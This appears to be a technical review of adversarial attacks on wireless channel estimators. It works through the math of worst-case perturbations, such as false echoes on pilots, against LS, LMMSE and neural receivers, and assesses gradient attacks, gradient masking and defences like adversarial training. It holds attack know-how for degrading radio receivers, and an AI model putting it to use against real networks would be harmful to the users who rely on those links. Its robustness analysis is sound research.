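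When the perturbation is weak, comparing only the added error can greatly exaggerate the advantage of knowing the noise. At a PNR of −20 dB, an attacker who knows the noise adds 1.34 to the LS error energy, while random noise adds only 0.064, a ratio of 21. But the total error is 7.74 with the informed attack and 6.46 with random noise, a difference of 0.8 dB.

### LMMSE and the false echo

Suppose the channel consists of echoes at 11 evenly spaced delays, called taps, all with the same average power. A single echo has the same magnitude on every tone and a phase that changes by a constant amount from one tone to the next. Every channel is then a combination of 11 such patterns, and the other 53 of the 64 possible patterns contain only noise.

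The channel energy of 64 gives each of the 11 patterns a power of 5.82, against a noise power of 0.1. LMMSE multiplies these patterns by 5.82/5.92 = 0.983 and removes the other 53. A perturbation inside the 11 patterns therefore adds 0.983²·ε², or about 0.97ε², to the error energy. Random noise of the same energy spreads evenly over all 64 patterns, so on average 11/64 of its energy falls inside the 11 patterns and it adds about 0.17ε². The attacker's perturbation thus adds 64/11 times as much error energy as random noise, a difference of 7.6 dB.

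The worst perturbation for this filter is a false echo at one of the 11 delays the receiver allows for. An attacker can compute one without the network's weights or gradients. Pilot contamination produces such an echo automatically if reflections of the attacker's signal fall within those delays.

The attacker needs the pilot sequence. The filter receives the perturbation as η = δ/x, so if the pilots x have pseudo-random phases that the attacker doesn't know, the division makes any pattern in δ noise-like. Against this LMMSE filter, the whole 7.6 dB advantage comes from knowing the pilots. Concentrating the perturbation on one tone doesn't help either, because a single tone spreads evenly over the 64 patterns and again adds 0.17ε².

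| Perturbation of energy 6.4 | NMSE of LS | NMSE of LMMSE |
|---|---|---|
| None | −10.0 dB | −17.7 dB |
| Random noise | −7.0 dB | −14.7 dB |
| Worst direction, current error unknown | −7.0 dB | −9.4 dB |
| Worst direction, current error known | −4.0 dB | −7.1 dB |

LMMSE has a lower error than LS in every row, although the attack in the third row raises its error by 8.3 dB and the LS error by only 3 dB. The same added error is a larger rise in dB when the clean error is lower, so the rise in dB is a poor way to compare the fragility of estimators with different clean errors. This also applies to a neural estimator that beats LMMSE without an attack, because its clean error is even lower.

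The last row needs the current error, which the filter makes in two ways. It lets through some noise, and it shrinks the true channel slightly. Noise accounts for about 98 percent of the error energy here, so the final 2.3 dB is out of reach for anyone outside the receiver. Krainovic, Soltanolkotabi and Heckel (2023), in *Learning Provably Robust Estimators for Inverse Problems via Jittering*, give this informed attacker's best perturbation in closed form, as a vector of length ε along the existing error. (Their printed formula has the sign of the shrinkage term reversed.)

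The result barely depends on the simplifying assumption of equal tap powers. If the tap powers instead decay by a factor of e every three taps, the gap between the worst direction and random noise grows from 7.6 to 8.0 dB.

### What a network can add

A trained estimator f is not a fixed matrix, but near a given input it behaves like one. For a small perturbation,

f(y + δ) ≈ f(y) + Jδ

where J is the Jacobian, the matrix that lists how much each output changes when each input changes. Networks treat real and imaginary parts as separate numbers, so J has two rows for every complex output and two columns for every complex input. The attacker's problem becomes

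maximise ‖e + Jδ‖² subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

with e = f(y) − h, the network's error before the attack.

The singular value decomposition breaks J into pairs of directions. An input of length 1 along the first direction v₁ produces an output of length σ₁, the largest singular value, and no other input of that length moves the output further. An attacker who maximises the displacement Jδ, as Balda and colleagues do, can leave e out. The best perturbation within an ℓ2 budget is then ±ε·v₁, which adds σ₁²ε² to the error. Random noise of the same energy adds ε² times the average of all the squared singular values, so the attacker's advantage over noise is

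σ₁² / average of σᵢ²

The ratio is 1 for LS, whose singular values are all 1, and 64/11 for the LMMSE example. With a pilot on every tone, each LMMSE gain is λ/(λ + σ²), which is always below 1. A trained network has no such limit, and a σ₁ well above 1 would indicate a weakness that no LMMSE filter has in this layout.

For their equal-energy baseline, Saini and colleagues draw Gaussian noise and rescale each draw to length ε, so that it has the same energy as the attack. Random draws rarely align with a weak direction. In the LMMSE example, the chance that a draw puts at least half its energy into the 11 sensitive patterns is about two in a hundred million.

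To show that training introduced a network's weakness, a study would have to run the same search against an LMMSE filter with good statistics and compare the two. Beating equal-energy noise by 7 dB is not enough evidence, because a false echo would do the same to a textbook filter.

The Jacobian of a channel estimator is small enough to compute in full. A network that turns 72 pilots into 1,008 channel values has a Jacobian of 2,016 by 144, or about 290,000 numbers, and a laptop can easily compute its singular values. By contrast, Balda and colleagues avoid storing the Jacobian for colour photographs of 680 by 480 pixels, because it would hold about 8 × 10¹¹ numbers.

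#### When the existing error matters

If the attacker does know e, the best direction is a compromise between v₁ and the direction that enlarges the existing error. Krainovic and colleagues show that for a linear estimator the exact worst case reduces to a search over one number λ. With J in the estimator's place, the same formula covers a linearised network:

worst error = min over λ ≥ σ₁² of [ λε² + Σ eᵢ² · λ/(λ − σᵢ²) ]

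Here eᵢ is the component of the error along the i-th output direction. For LS, where every σᵢ is 1, the minimum is at λ = 1 + ‖e‖/ε, and the formula gives (‖e‖ + ε)², as expected.

The most damaging direction can change as the budget grows. Consider a network that multiplies its input by 3 in one direction and leaves it unchanged in another, and suppose the existing error has length 1 and lies entirely in the unchanged direction. With ε = 0.1, pushing along the existing error does more damage, giving a squared error of 1.1² = 1.21, compared with 1 + 0.3² = 1.09 for the amplified direction. With ε = 1, the amplified direction does more damage, giving 10 compared with 4. The formula gives a true maximum of 10.125 for this larger budget, which the attacker reaches by putting nearly the whole budget into the amplified direction and a small share into the unchanged one.

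#### Where the straight line fails

The approximation holds only near the point where the attacker computed J. Suppose a network has learned soft thresholding, which deletes any tap weaker than 1 and shrinks the others by 1. Its slope in an empty tap is zero, so J predicts that a false echo there has no effect. But an echo of amplitude 2.53, which uses the whole example budget, reaches the estimate with amplitude 1.53. J can also overestimate damage. If the network keeps strong taps unchanged and deletes weak ones, its output rises almost vertically at the threshold, so J predicts enormous damage there, although the output can't jump by more than the threshold.

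A simple test of whether an estimator responds linearly to a perturbation is to double ε and check whether the added squared error quadruples. Krainovic and colleagues, citing earlier studies of image reconstruction, report that the squared error from ℓ2 attacks grows roughly in proportion to the perturbation's energy in most problems, as it would with a linear response. Channel estimators may behave similarly, but studies have to check this for each network.

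### One step along the gradient

Most published attacks skip the singular values and use the gradient of the squared error, which standard software computes in one backward pass through the network. At the clean input, the gradient is

g = 2Jᵀe

A small perturbation δ raises the error by about gᵀδ, where g is the gradient of the error with respect to the estimator's input. The attacker chooses the δ that maximises gᵀδ within its budget, and that choice depends on the norm used to measure the budget.

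- Under an ℓ2 limit, δ = ε·g/‖g‖₂, a step straight along the gradient. This is the fast gradient method.
- Under an ℓ∞ limit, δ = ε·sign(g), because each entry can independently take its full allowance in whichever direction helps. This is the fast gradient sign method.
- Under an ℓ1 limit, the attacker puts the whole budget on the input with the largest gradient entry.

For the gradient g = (3, −4), the ℓ2 step ε·(0.6, −0.8) raises the error by 5ε to first order. The sign step ε·(1, −1) raises it by 7ε but uses twice the energy. Scaled down to the same energy as the ℓ2 step, it raises the error by 4.95ε. The sign step wastes more energy when the gradient entries differ widely in size. If they follow a Gaussian distribution, it needs about 2 dB more energy than the ℓ2 step for the same first-order effect. This is a reason to prefer the ℓ2 step when the attacker's transmit power is limited.

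Ribeiro and Schön describe a case where the choice of norm reverses the conclusion about model size. They consider a predictor that averages m weakly informative inputs. As m grows, the ordinary error falls as 1/m, but the worst error under a fixed ℓ∞ bound grows in proportion to m. This growth comes entirely from the extra energy that an ℓ∞ bound allows as inputs are added. Under a fixed ℓ2 bound, the damage to the same predictor levels off. A researcher who adds tones while holding an ℓ∞ bound constant could easily mistake the effect of this extra energy for growing fragility.

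A single gradient step finds the most damaging perturbation in the LMMSE example, because the gradient points along the existing error, which lies within the 11 sensitive patterns, and those all have the same gain. This does not hold in the two-direction network. The existing error there has no component in the amplified direction, so the gradient points entirely along the unchanged direction. A step of length 1 then produces an error of 4, while the largest possible error for that length is 10.125.

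Balda and colleagues note that maximising ‖Jδ‖ under an ℓ∞ limit is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. The limit confines δ to a box, and the maximum is at one of the corners. With 64 complex tones, the box has 2¹²⁸ corners. Their greedy method fixes one sign of δ at a time, which is fast but not guaranteed to find the best corner.

### Projected gradient attacks

If the network is nonlinear, the gradient changes as the input is perturbed, so a better attack takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each one. The standard version is called projected gradient descent (PGD), although the attacker performs gradient ascent. Saini and colleagues run it as follows for an ℓ2 budget.

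1. Draw complex Gaussian noise and rescale it to length ε. This is the starting perturbation.
2. Compute the gradient of the attack's objective at the current perturbation, and rescale the gradient to length 1.
3. Add the rescaled gradient times a step size.
4. If the result is longer than ε, shrink it back to length ε. Otherwise leave it alone.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of rounds.

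Step 4 is the projection. Suppose the budget is ℓ2 with ε = 1 and the perturbation is (0.6, 0.8). A step of 0.5 along the first entry gives (1.1, 0.8), which has length 1.36. Dividing by 1.36 gives (0.81, 0.59), which is back on the boundary but has a larger first entry than before. For an ℓ∞ budget, the projection instead clips every entry to the range from −ε to ε.

The steps must be large enough for the perturbation to reach the boundary of the budget and then move along it. Krainovic and colleagues take N steps of length 2.5ε/N, for a total path of 2.5 times the budget's radius ε. Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020), in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, run the search from several random starts and keep the worst result, since a single run can end at a minor local maximum.

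#### Why the start has to be random

Like the gradient of the displacement, the error gradient 2Jᵀe can be zero at the clean input. This happens whenever the clean estimate is exact, however sensitive the network is there, and the sign method then returns no perturbation. The estimate of a simulated channel at high SNR can be very close to exact.

A search can also miss the weak direction when the error is nonzero. In the two-direction network, a search that starts from zero moves along the unchanged direction, where the slope towards the amplified direction is always zero, and stops at 4. Any search that starts with a small component in the amplified direction avoids this, because that component grows faster than the other with each step.

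For a linear estimator whose clean error is zero, the gradient at δ is 2JᵀJδ, so the search amounts to repeatedly applying JᵀJ and rescaling, which is the power method for finding the largest singular value of J. It converges slowly when the two largest singular values are close, but perturbations along either singular direction then cause almost the same error.

Gradients can also vanish numerically inside the receiver, causing the search to fail even when a damaging perturbation exists. Because of this effect, called gradient masking, a failed PGD attack doesn't establish robustness.

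#### Leaving out the projection

The update rules that Catak and colleagues print for the iterative attacks in their channel estimation study don't include a projection. Their basic iterative method adds ε·sign(g) in each of N rounds. An entry whose gradient keeps the same sign for 10 rounds moves by 10ε, so its perturbation has 100 times the energy of the one-step attack (20 dB more). Their version of PGD adds random noise to the gradient instead of using a random start, and their momentum method computes a momentum term but doesn't use it in the final update.

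Attack software normally clips the perturbation after every step, so the experiments may have stayed within the budget even though the printed rules don't enforce it. Reporting the measured length of the finished perturbation would show whether they did. Without it, a reader can't tell whether an iterative attack did more damage because it found a better direction or because it used more power.

Zhai and colleagues instead check the transmitted waveform each time the generator produces one, and scale it down if its energy exceeds the budget. This keeps every optimisation step within the budget.

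#### Worst case or average case

An attacker that runs PGD on the current channel and noise finds a separate perturbation for every transmission, so the reported figure is the average of many maxima. An attacker who knows neither has to choose one perturbation, or one generator, with the highest average damage over simulated channels and noise. The average of the maxima is always at least as large as the maximum of the average:

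E[ max over δ of ‖f(y + δ) − h‖² ] ≥ max over δ of E[ ‖f(y + δ) − h‖² ]

In the LMMSE example, the left side is −7.1 dB and the right side is −9.4 dB, as shown in the table. The gap can be much wider for a network whose weak direction changes with the input, because a fixed perturbation can't match that direction for every input.

### Robust estimators and the limits of shrinking

Channel estimation is an inverse problem, which means recovering a signal from noisy or incomplete measurements. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) is the best-studied example. Several groups have worked out worst-case errors for MRI, and some of their results apply directly to pilots.

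Krainovic and colleagues study a random signal confined to d of n dimensions, plus Gaussian noise. The LMMSE example is the case d = 11 and n = 64. They look for the linear filter with the smallest worst-case error when the attacker knows both signal and noise. This filter still keeps the 11 patterns and removes the rest, but it shrinks the 11 a little more than the LMMSE filter does. For an attack energy of 6.4, their formula lowers the multiplier from 0.983 to 0.941.

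That extra shrinkage improves the error under the worst attack by only about 0.1 dB and makes the error without an attack about 0.45 dB worse. A false echo at a plausible delay looks like part of the channel, so a linear filter can only weaken it by weakening the real echoes too. If the attacker's energy exceeds the channel's, the best linear estimator always returns zero.

They also prove that jittering, which means adding extra random noise to the inputs during training, produces the robust filter. In the example, the extra noise has power 0.27 per tone on top of the receiver's 0.1, as if the receiver were 5.7 dB noisier than it is. They then tested jittering on images with a convolutional network. It matched training on adversarial examples for denoising, with a fraction of the computation, but fell somewhat short for deblurring and MRI.

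The proof covers denoising, where the receiver measures every value it wants to estimate, and extends to sparser pilots only in some layouts. It still holds if every fourth tone carries a pilot, because the 16 pilots separate the 11 taps equally well. The attacker's advantage over random noise then shrinks to 16/11, or 1.6 dB, because the filter has fewer patterns to remove. But the same energy of 6.4 does more total damage. On 16 pilots, it gives a PSR of −4 dB, and the worst direction adds an NMSE of 0.35, compared with 0.097 when all 64 tones carry pilots.

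Real echoes also arrive between the sampled delays, and each of them leaks a little into all 64 patterns, so the 11-pattern model is an approximation. The theory departs further from practice in its budget, which limits the perturbation at the estimator's input, while a radio attacker has limited power at its own antenna. Zhai and colleagues write the shift in their LMMSE estimate as the filter applied to whatever arrives through the attacker's channel g. The worst signal to transmit therefore depends on both the filter and g. Even LS has a weak direction when transmit power is the limit, because the attacker does the most damage by putting all its power on the tone where g is strongest.

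### Are networks worse than classical methods?

Genzel and colleagues tested more than 25 networks on image and signal recovery and ran the same attack against total-variation minimisation, a classical method that looks for the image that fits the data with the fewest abrupt changes. They criticise an earlier study by Antun and colleagues, which reported alarming instabilities, for attacking only the learned methods. In Genzel and colleagues' tests, the gap between the effects of adversarial and random noise was about as wide for the classical method as for the networks, and in every scenario some networks were at least as robust as the classical method.

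The transfer test by Genzel and colleagues closely parallels the false echo. At high noise levels, their attack made one network draw ellipses that weren't in the original image. The same ellipses appeared when they gave the perturbed measurements to the classical method. The attack had put evidence of ellipses into the data, so any method that fits the data would find them. Perturbations designed against the classical method didn't transfer to the networks.

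The networks' robustness depended on noise in the training data. One network trained on noiseless measurements failed abruptly once the adversarial perturbation reached about 15 percent of the measurement's norm, a PSR of roughly −16 dB, but the same design trained with noise did not. Channel estimators usually train on simulated noisy pilots, so they already get some of this protection.

The comparison is limited because Genzel and colleagues start from noiseless measurements, so their attacker controls the whole disturbance, whereas a receiver has noise before the attack begins. Images and channels also have different statistics, so showing that networks can match a classical method in MRI doesn't establish that any particular channel estimator does.

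### Accuracy that requires instability

*The troublesome kernel* (Gottschling, Antun and colleagues, 2020) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion for problems with fewer measurements than unknowns. The kernel of a measurement operator is the set of signals whose measurements are all zero. If two quite different signals produce nearly the same measurements, any method that recovers both accurately is unstable, whatever its architecture, because a tiny change in its input must change its output a lot.

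When pilots are sparse, different channels can produce identical pilot values, and no estimator can tell them apart from the pilots alone. For example, if only every eighth of the 64 tones carries a pilot, an echo at delay 0 and an echo at delay 8 give the same values on all eight pilots, although the two channels differ on every tone in between.

A network might still learn to separate the two channels from another feature of the signal. In a particular building, for example, the long echo might always come with a weaker echo at delay 3, with a tenth of its amplitude. The weaker echo changes the eight pilots by a Euclidean distance of 0.28, while the two full channels are 11.3 apart. If the network estimates both channels with an NMSE of −20 dB, then somewhere between the two inputs its output must change at least 34 times as much as its input. LMMSE interpolation from the same pilots would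 have a gain of at most about 2.8. An attacker who adds the weaker echo, at a PSR of −20 dB, can switch the network's estimate from one channel to the other.

This example is hypothetical, but networks trained on a single site do learn such regularities, and some of their advantage over classical filters probably comes from them. At an SNR of 10 dB, the noise on the eight pilots has a typical length of 0.89, three times the size of the clue, so a network trained at that level can't rely on it. At 30 dB the noise falls to 0.09 and the clue becomes usable.

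In *To Be or Not to Be Stable, That Is the Question*, Evangelista, Loli Piccolomini and colleagues study the trade-off for problems that are ill-conditioned but not underdetermined. In these problems, some differences between signals barely change the measurements. A receiver faces such a problem when its pilots cover only part of the band and it has to extrapolate to the rest.

Genzel and colleagues' results don't contradict the theorem, because it applies only to methods that recover nearly indistinguishable signals, and a network that does not recover both signals in such a pair can remain stable. In channel estimation, strong amplification is therefore most likely when sparse pilots are combined with high SNR and training data with strong regularities. With dense pilots and moderate SNR, a network is much less likely to be more sensitive than LMMSE.

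## Simulated attacks on neural estimators and the defences tested

Researchers can calculate the worst perturbation for a linear filter algebraically, but for a neural network they have to search for it. The early simulations of attacks on neural channel estimators used weak searches, which overstate a network's robustness, and oversized perturbation budgets, which understate it.

### Five attacks on a small convolutional network

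Catak and colleagues generated their data with an example from MATLAB's 5G Toolbox, MathWorks' *Deep Learning Data Synthesis for 5G Channel Estimation*, which simulates a link with one antenna at each end. The data consist of 256 transmissions, each a grid of 612 tones by 14 time slots, with SNRs between 0 and 10 dB. Their estimator has three convolutional layers and 6,977 parameters, and treats the real and imaginary parts of a grid as separate images. Its MSE without an attack is about 0.028 per real number. If the channel has an average power of 1 per tone, the average power per real number is 0.5, so the NMSE is about −12.5 dB.

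The attacker knows the network's weights and adds the perturbation directly to its input. Catak and colleagues tried five attacks: the one-step fast gradient sign method, three iterative methods (the basic iterative method, PGD and a momentum method), and the Carlini and Wagner attack. For all but the last, which has no fixed budget, ε ranged from 0.1 to 3.0 per real number.

A perturbation of 3.0 may be small or large, depending on the size of the inputs. The sample values in the paper have magnitudes between 0.90 and 0.97. If the network's inputs have that scale, an attacker who moves both the real and imaginary parts of a value by 3.0 adds 18 times the signal's power. The table gives the maximum PSR for each ε, assuming inputs of unit power, and the resulting MSE. The last two columns give results for a second network, which Catak and colleagues protected with a defence called distillation.

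| ε | Maximum PSR | Undefended, one step | Undefended, PGD | Distilled, one step | Distilled, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −17.0 dB | 0.0285 | 0.0284 | 0.0279 | 0.0282 |
| 0.5 | −3.0 dB | 0.0347 | 0.0368 | 0.0279 | 0.0292 |
| 1.0 | +3.0 dB | 0.0530 | 0.0730 | 0.0281 | 0.0292 |
| 2.0 | +9.0 dB | 0.1212 | 0.1925 | 0.0289 | 0.0292 |
| 3.0 | +12.6 dB | 0.2345 | 0.3170 | 0.0301 | 0.0292 |

At ε = 0.1, no attack on the undefended network raises the MSE by more than 0.0004, which is less than the variation of about 0.0005 in the clean MSE between rows of the results. The highest MSE in the study is 0.324, which the momentum method reaches at ε = 3.0. This is more than eleven times the clean error, but the corresponding NMSE of −1.9 dB is still better than always estimating the channel as zero.

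An attacker with 18 times the signal's power should do much more damage. With ε = 3.0 it could cancel nearly every input value without using gradients or knowing the weights. The network would then receive zeros whatever the channel was and return the same grid every time, so its MSE would be at least the variance of the channel, about 0.5. None of the five attacks raised the MSE that far, so either their searches were weak or the real inputs were larger than the printed samples.

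Catak and colleagues base their conclusion that the network is "significantly vulnerable" on perturbations about as strong as the signal or stronger. Random noise of that strength would probably damage most estimators too. They didn't test random noise of equal energy, so it's unclear from their results how much of the damage came from the design of the perturbation.

The success ratio, which is the increase in error divided by the error under attack, indicates how evenly an attack damaged the grids, which the average MSE does not. With the one-step attack at ε = 3.0, the average MSE grew by a factor of 8.3. If every grid had suffered equally, the ratio would be 0.88. The reported value is 0.69, so the attack must have damaged some grids much more than others. For the iterative attacks, the expected and reported ratios are both about 0.9, which suggests that these attacks damaged nearly all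 grids to a similar degree.

### Distillation and gradient masking

Defensive distillation began as a defence for image classifiers. A large "teacher" network learns the task, and a smaller "student" then trains on the teacher's outputs. In a classifier, those outputs are probabilities that the designer has smoothed, which is supposed to make the student less sensitive to small changes in its input.

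Catak and colleagues give the distillation formulas for classifiers, but a channel estimator has no class probabilities to smooth, so their experiments use a regression version. The student network has the same 6,977 parameters as the undefended network and learns from both the true channel and the predictions of a teacher about three times its size. Its clean MSE is 0.0256, slightly better than the undefended network's 0.0277.

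The student's MSE stays at about 0.0292 under all three iterative methods as ε rises from 0.5 to 3.0, a 36-fold increase in the attacker's energy. Larger budgets did make these methods more effective against the undefended network, so short steps probably do not explain the plateau, assuming that Catak and colleagues used the same settings for both networks.

The one-step attack also causes a higher MSE at ε = 3.0 (0.0301) than any of the three iterative attacks. The iterative attacks are allowed the same perturbations, so the worst-case MSE at this budget is at least 0.0301, and none of them found the worst case.

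Even the one-step attack seems to do less damage than random noise of equal energy. Each output of the student depends on a patch of at most 17 by 17 inputs. Averaging over such a patch, with weights that leave a constant channel unchanged, lets through at least 1/289 of the energy of random noise. Random changes of ±1 should therefore add at least 0.0035 to the MSE. At ε = 1.0, the one-step attack added 0.0003 and PGD added 0.0013. The estimate is rough because the student is not exactly an averaging filter, but an equal-energy noise test would have revealed the problem.

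These are signs of gradient masking, in which the computed gradient is zero or meaningless, so attack algorithms stop or search in the wrong directions even though damaging perturbations may exist. Catak and colleagues themselves say that distillation works because it reduces gradients to zero.

The student's low clean error shows that it follows changes in the channel, since an estimator that didn't respond to its input would return the same channel every time. It must therefore also follow a false change that looks like a real one.

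Carlini and Wagner designed the attacks in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* partly to defeat defensive distillation in image classifiers, and they succeeded. Catak and colleagues ran a version of the Carlini and Wagner attack, which raised the student's MSE by only 0.0001. But that attack is designed to keep perturbations small, so the small rise in MSE is weak evidence about the worst case.

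A transfer test would attack the student with perturbations computed on the undefended network, which is the same size and trained on the same data. These perturbations should also damage a student that has similar weaknesses. If they raised the student's MSE well above 0.03, its robustness would be an artefact of its gradients. If they didn't, the student would still have to withstand a gradient-free search, such as feeding it the pilots of a different channel.

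### Training on attacked pilots

Adversarial training exposes the network to attacks during training so that it learns to give better estimates despite them, rather than trying to hide its weaknesses. Mendonça and colleagues adapted the method to channel estimation.

Mendonça and colleagues simulated a link with 64 tones, all of which carry pilots. The channel model represents a pedestrian moving at 4 km/h. The transmitter clips its signal peaks and uses a guard interval half as long as the channel's echoes. The network has one hidden layer and takes the LS estimate as 128 real numbers. They trained a separate network for each SNR, with 3,000 samples.

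Ordinary training looks for the weights θ with the lowest average loss. Adversarial training replaces the loss on each sample with the worst loss an attacker could cause within the budget:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over ‖η‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(ĥ_LS + η), h) ]

Researchers call this min-max training because the inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. For each small batch of samples, the computer does the following.

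1. It computes the gradient of the network's loss with respect to each LS estimate.
2. It moves every real number in the LS estimate by ε in the direction that raises the loss.
3. It computes the loss on these perturbed estimates and adjusts the weights to reduce it.

Step 3 treats the perturbation η as fixed, although it depends on the weights. This is valid if η is the true worst perturbation, because Danskin's theorem then guarantees that the gradient of the loss at η is also the gradient of the worst-case loss. Mendonça and colleagues use a single sign step, which only approximates the worst η.

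In the second experiment, the attacker's objective also penalises damage to the LS estimate, and ε shrinks as the SNR rises. Because the penalty doesn't depend on the network's weights, it affects training only by changing which perturbations the attacker chooses.

Mendonça and colleagues, who report their results as curves, found that adversarial training lowered the network's error under attack. In the second experiment, the adversarially trained network also matched or beat the standard one on unattacked pilots.

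This is better than the theory of robust linear filters predicts. In the LMMSE example with 11 echoes, the robust filter's clean error was about 0.45 dB higher than the ordinary filter's. But that theory assumes the channel statistics are known exactly, whereas a network trained on only 3,000 samples can overfit them. Perturbing the samples during training often reduces overfitting, which could explain why the robust network improved even without an attack.

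Their comparison of designed perturbations with random jamming is less informative because, under the printed formulas, the random jammer is about 17 dB stronger if the pilots have unit power. Even so, the attack inside the receiver hurt the standard network most in the first experiment. If the printed formulas are right, this would suggest that the network is extremely fragile, because the worst direction for the LMMSE filter is only 7.6 dB more damaging than random noise.

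The LS error shows how much energy the attack delivered, and it gives a reason to doubt the printed power. At an SNR of 20 dB, noise alone gives LS an error of 0.01 per tone. A perturbation of 0.01 on each of the real and imaginary parts adds 0.0002 on average, and at most 0.003 if it lines up perfectly with the noise. The LS curve should therefore show a large gap only at very high SNR. Mendonça and colleagues describe a significant gap, which would fit a perturbation stronger than the formula gives but could also come from the high-SNR end of the curves.

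The transmitted version of the attack did about as much damage as the random jammer in the first experiment. Mendonça and colleagues normalise the transmitted signal and rescale it to a power threshold, which they write with the same symbols as a noise variance, so the signal may simply have had the same power as the jammer.

The defence has been tested only against a weak attack, the same single gradient-sign step used in training. A network can learn to produce a misleading gradient at the clean input, which defeats one-step attacks but not attacks that take several steps from random starting points. Testing with PGD, or with perturbations transferred from the standard network, would show whether the improvement is real.

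### A recurrent estimator with implausible accuracy

Tran, Tran and Dinh (2026), in *A Novel LSTM-based OFDM Channel Estimation for Adversarial Attack Defending*, applied the same min-max training to an LSTM (long short-term memory) network, a recurrent network that processes a sequence one item at a time and keeps a memory of earlier items. They hope the network can recognise and ignore corrupted values by using the natural correlations between tones and time slots, which an attacker would find hard to distort.

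Their simulation closely follows that of Mendonça and colleagues, with 64 tones and the same kind of pedestrian channel, but with SNRs from 0 to 40 dB. The attacker again perturbs the LS estimate inside the receiver with one sign step. They don't state ε. The degradation ratio in the table is the MSE under attack divided by the clean MSE.

| Estimator | MSE under attack | Degradation ratio |
|---|---|---|
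| LS | 10.17 | 1.01 |
| One hidden layer, standard training | 0.00931 | 4.32 |
| One hidden layer, adversarial training | 0.00790 | 1.22 |
| Convolutional network | 0.0196 | 1.42 |
| LSTM, adversarial training | 0.00000596 | 1.11 |

The LSTM's reported error is implausibly low. Even if the channel had only one echo, at a delay the network knew exactly, the network could do no better with one pilot symbol than average the noise over 64 tones, which reduces the noise power by a factor of 64. Averaged over SNRs from 0 to 40 dB, this leaves an MSE of about 0.0017 for a channel of unit power, almost 300 times the reported value. The network might have averaged over many pilot symbols, or the channel might have changed so little across the dataset that the network could memorise it. In either case, the result is weak evidence of how the LSTM would cope with a new channel.

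The LS row is also suspicious. LS should have an MSE of at most about 1 in this SNR range, but its error is enormous even without the attack, and Tran and colleagues report that its estimates have almost no correlation with the true channel. The attack therefore barely changes the LS error in relative terms. Tran and colleagues attribute this small effect to the attack targeting neural networks, but LS has no protection against the perturbation η, which goes directly into its estimate.

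The two networks with one hidden layer allow a fairer test of adversarial training. Training on attacked pilots modestly lowered the MSE under attack, from 0.00931 to 0.00790 (0.7 dB), while the degradation ratio fell from 4.3 to 1.2. If the ratio applies to the average errors, the clean MSE must have roughly tripled, from about 0.0022 to 0.0065. However, Tran and colleagues describe the two networks as performing similarly on clean pilots, so the ratio may instead be an average over SNRs that the highest SNRs dominate. The absolute errors matter more than the ratio, because an estimator can improve its ratio by performing worse on clean pilots.

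### When the decoder hides the gradient

Saini and colleagues encountered gradient masking when they attacked two undefended neural receivers. These were the NeuralReceiver from the simulation library Sionna, with about 4.9 million parameters, and a reduced version of DeepRx with about 0.6 million, which also takes an LS estimate as input. The carrier frequency is 3.5 GHz, and the perturbation has an ℓ2 budget over the whole grid.

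A neural receiver may not output a channel estimate, so damage is naturally measured by the block error rate, the fraction of data blocks that the receiver fails to decode. The natural attack is therefore to raise the error of the decoded bits. Saini and colleagues tried this with a single gradient step and with 100 steps of PGD, but neither did noticeably better than Gaussian noise of the same energy. All three left the block error rate at its normal level up to a PSR of −8 dB and made almost every block fail at 0 dB.

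The cause lies in the decoder of the error-correcting code. It works on soft bits, whose sign gives the bit and whose size gives the confidence. The code contains parity checks, which require certain groups of bits to add up to an even number. In each round, the decoder uses these checks to update its confidence in each bit. It combines two soft bits a and b into

2·tanh⁻¹( tanh(a/2) · tanh(b/2) )

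The result is close to the less confident of the two inputs. For a = 10 and b = 2, it is almost exactly 2. If a falls to 9, the result changes by only about 0.0006, because tanh is nearly flat for large inputs. An attacker trying to change the confident bit therefore gets almost no gradient.

The decoder repeats such updates for ten rounds. Saini and colleagues measured the gradient of the loss after each round and found that it shrinks by a factor of 10 to 100 per round until it reaches a numerical floor after four or five rounds. The gradient of the final error has a length of about 10⁻⁷ for the NeuralReceiver and 10⁻⁹ for DeepRx. PGD rescales each gradient to length 1, so a small gradient is harmless if its direction is accurate. At the numerical floor, however, the direction may be mostly rounding error.

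The flat tanh function may not be the only cause, because the cross-entropy loss on the decoded bits also flattens as the decoder grows more confident. Its slope is about 10⁻⁷ for a correct soft bit of size 16. Confidence normally grows from round to round, so the per-round measurement doesn't separate the two effects. In either case, the attack has to avoid the end of the decoder.

Saini and colleagues tried two replacements. One adds up the losses after every decoding round, so that the early rounds still supply a useful gradient. The other ignores the decoder and looks only at the soft bits that enter it:

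average over all coded bits of max(0, m − s·ℓ)

Here ℓ is the soft bit, s is +1 or −1 according to the true bit, and m = 2 is a margin. A correct soft bit of size 5 contributes nothing, a correct one of size 0.5 contributes 1.5, and a wrong one of size 3 contributes 5. Raising this average therefore focuses the attack on bits that are already wrong or uncertain. At the clean input, the gradient of this average is about 10⁻³ long for both receivers, at least 10,000 times as long as the gradient of the end-to-end loss.

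#### Results on channels the attacker hasn't seen

PGD perturbations computed with either replacement loss made almost every block fail on the channel they were optimised for, even at a PSR of −12 dB. This attacker knows the current channel, noise and codeword. Saini and colleagues then applied the same perturbations to new channels, which is closer to what an attacker could do in advance. The table gives the block error rates on the new channels.

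| Receiver | Loss that the attacker maximises | PSR of −12 dB | PSR of −4 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralReceiver | after every decoding round | 0.00014 | 0.77 |
| NeuralReceiver | before the decoder | 0.23 | 0.76 |
| DeepRx | after every decoding round | 0.000014 | 0.54 |
| DeepRx | before the decoder | 0.03 | 0.72 |

The perturbations from the loss after every round were mostly specific to one channel and had almost no effect on others at low power. Those from the pre-decoder loss transferred much better. On the NeuralReceiver, they made half of the blocks fail on unseen channels at a PSR of −10 dB, compared with −5 dB for perturbations from the loss after every round and −1.5 dB for Gaussian noise. Causing the same failure rate on DeepRx took 1 to 3 dB more power in each case. The SNR in these tests was roughly 5 dB, so a perturbation at −10 dB has about a third of the noise's power.

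The perturbations that transferred best were concentrated on the pilot slots. They probably transferred well because these slots are in the same positions for every channel.

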